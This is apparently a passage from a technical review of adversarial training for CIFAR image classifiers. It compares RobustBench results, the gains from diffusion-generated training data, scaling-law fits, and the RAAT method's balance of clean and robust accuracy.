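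Early stopping matters at least as much. In Zi and colleagues' 300-epoch run, standard training loses 3.7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints, slightly more than TRADES's lead in their main comparison. Pang and colleagues start from the observation that most proposed improvements to adversarial training help less than stopping early. On RobustBench, the network from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which relies on early stopping, has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES on both. Some of its advantage comes from its size, since it is a WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network.

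Data augmentation can improve accuracy more than a teacher does. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) with 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, without extra data. On CIFAR-100, the same method reaches 65.45% clean and 27.67% robust accuracy. All four figures are higher than RSLAD's for the same architecture, with a 7.7-point difference in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

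### The RobustBench leaders in 2026

As of April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its loss is TRADES with β = 5, so the leading method is still self-distillation, with no separate teacher. The main change to the targets is label smoothing of 0.1, which with ten classes gives the correct class a target probability of 0.91 on the clean image.

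Most of the progress since 2019 comes from elsewhere. The newer networks train on images from diffusion models, which generate new pictures resembling CIFAR-10.

| Training | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Decoupled KL loss | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| Decoupled KL loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
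| TRADES loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| TRADES loss | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| TRADES loss (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

With the decoupled KL loss, adding 20 million generated images raises robust accuracy by 10.6 points, even though the network is slightly smaller. With the same images and network, replacing the TRADES loss with the decoupled version raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.3. Generated data alone therefore accounts for about half of the 20.6-point difference between the first and last rows. Larger networks and more data together account for another 6.4 points, and better training without extra data accounts for about 4. This division is rough because the rows come from different papers with different training recipes.

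*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of network size, because it trained three networks on the same 100 million generated images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a variant of ResNet-18, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. Size may matter less without the extra images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, going from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 without extra data added only 0.3 points, though these two are closer in size.

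Bartoldson and colleagues model how size and data combine. For a network with N weights and D training images, they fit the loss under attack as

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is a floor, and both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. In a separate fit for one of the better generators, the most efficient use of ten times the compute is a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large, because extra images help less.

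Their fits predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. In a small study, people also scored around 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading network. The attack had changed roughly 10% of the images so much that their original labels no longer applied. If that estimate holds, the best possible score on this benchmark is below 100%, and hard labels are sometimes wrong at ε = 8/255.

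*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a diffusion model's internal representations to the same recipe as an extra training signal. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this raises clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%. According to the paper, methods designed against robust overfitting tend to lose clean accuracy when combined with generated data. This is consistent with the decoupled loss's small trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With hundreds of millions of images, a network has little chance to memorise any of them, so soft targets may have less overfitting to prevent.

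The leading network on CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted their training recipe, including the TRADES loss, from the paper that introduced this network.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness as well. A network with an added operation called MeanSparse has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would put it first on RobustBench, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers this to 73.10%. Another entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack also uses adversarial examples from a related network. RobustBench therefore ranks entries by their lowest known robust accuracy.

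### Easing the trade-off

The leading robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than naturally trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench networks with naturally trained networks of the same or a related architecture. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, and none was more accurate than its match. More than half of these matches use a related architecture because no figure has been published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points.

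Wang, Ye and colleagues tried to reduce this drop in clean accuracy by perturbing some images less. They define boundary images as those the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of size 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Changing the perturbation of these images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images reduced robustness considerably.

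Robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT) attacks boundary images at a tenth of ε and adds a consistency term. To compute this term, RAAT attacks two augmented versions of a photograph, such as different crops, and blends the two adversarial images. The prediction on the blend should match the same blend of the two clean predictions. If the clean predictions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the target for an equal blend is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). RAAT therefore uses both the hard label on the adversarial image, as standard training does, and a soft target from the network itself.

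| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 59.95% / 27.27% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 59.51% / 27.71% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

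Each cell again gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. RAAT gains 0.5 to 1.2 points of robust accuracy over standard training, and its clean accuracy changes by −0.1 to +2.0 points. On CIFAR-10, RAAT is about as robust as TRADES and has 2.2 to 4.0 points higher clean accuracy. RAAT eases the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it needs more compute per epoch because it attacks two versions of every image. An older consistency method that also uses two versions reaches 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and RAAT's lead over it is within the variation between runs.

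The MART paper started from the finding that leaving misclassified images unperturbed drastically lowered robustness. RAAT leaves them nearly unperturbed but is still more robust than standard training. Its published objective uses the small perturbation on misclassified images too, because an attack of a tenth of the size leaves them misclassified, and it applies the consistency term only to correctly classified images. A very small perturbation may be enough to prevent the drop in robustness, or the consistency term may make up for it on the correctly classified images.

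Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger 2023 method that averages the network's weights over training. With a variant of ResNet-18, this raised ReBAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and robust accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%. RSLAD's ResNet-18 has slightly higher clean accuracy than this combination on both datasets, but its robust accuracy is 0.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points lower on CIFAR-100, although it learned from a much larger teacher.
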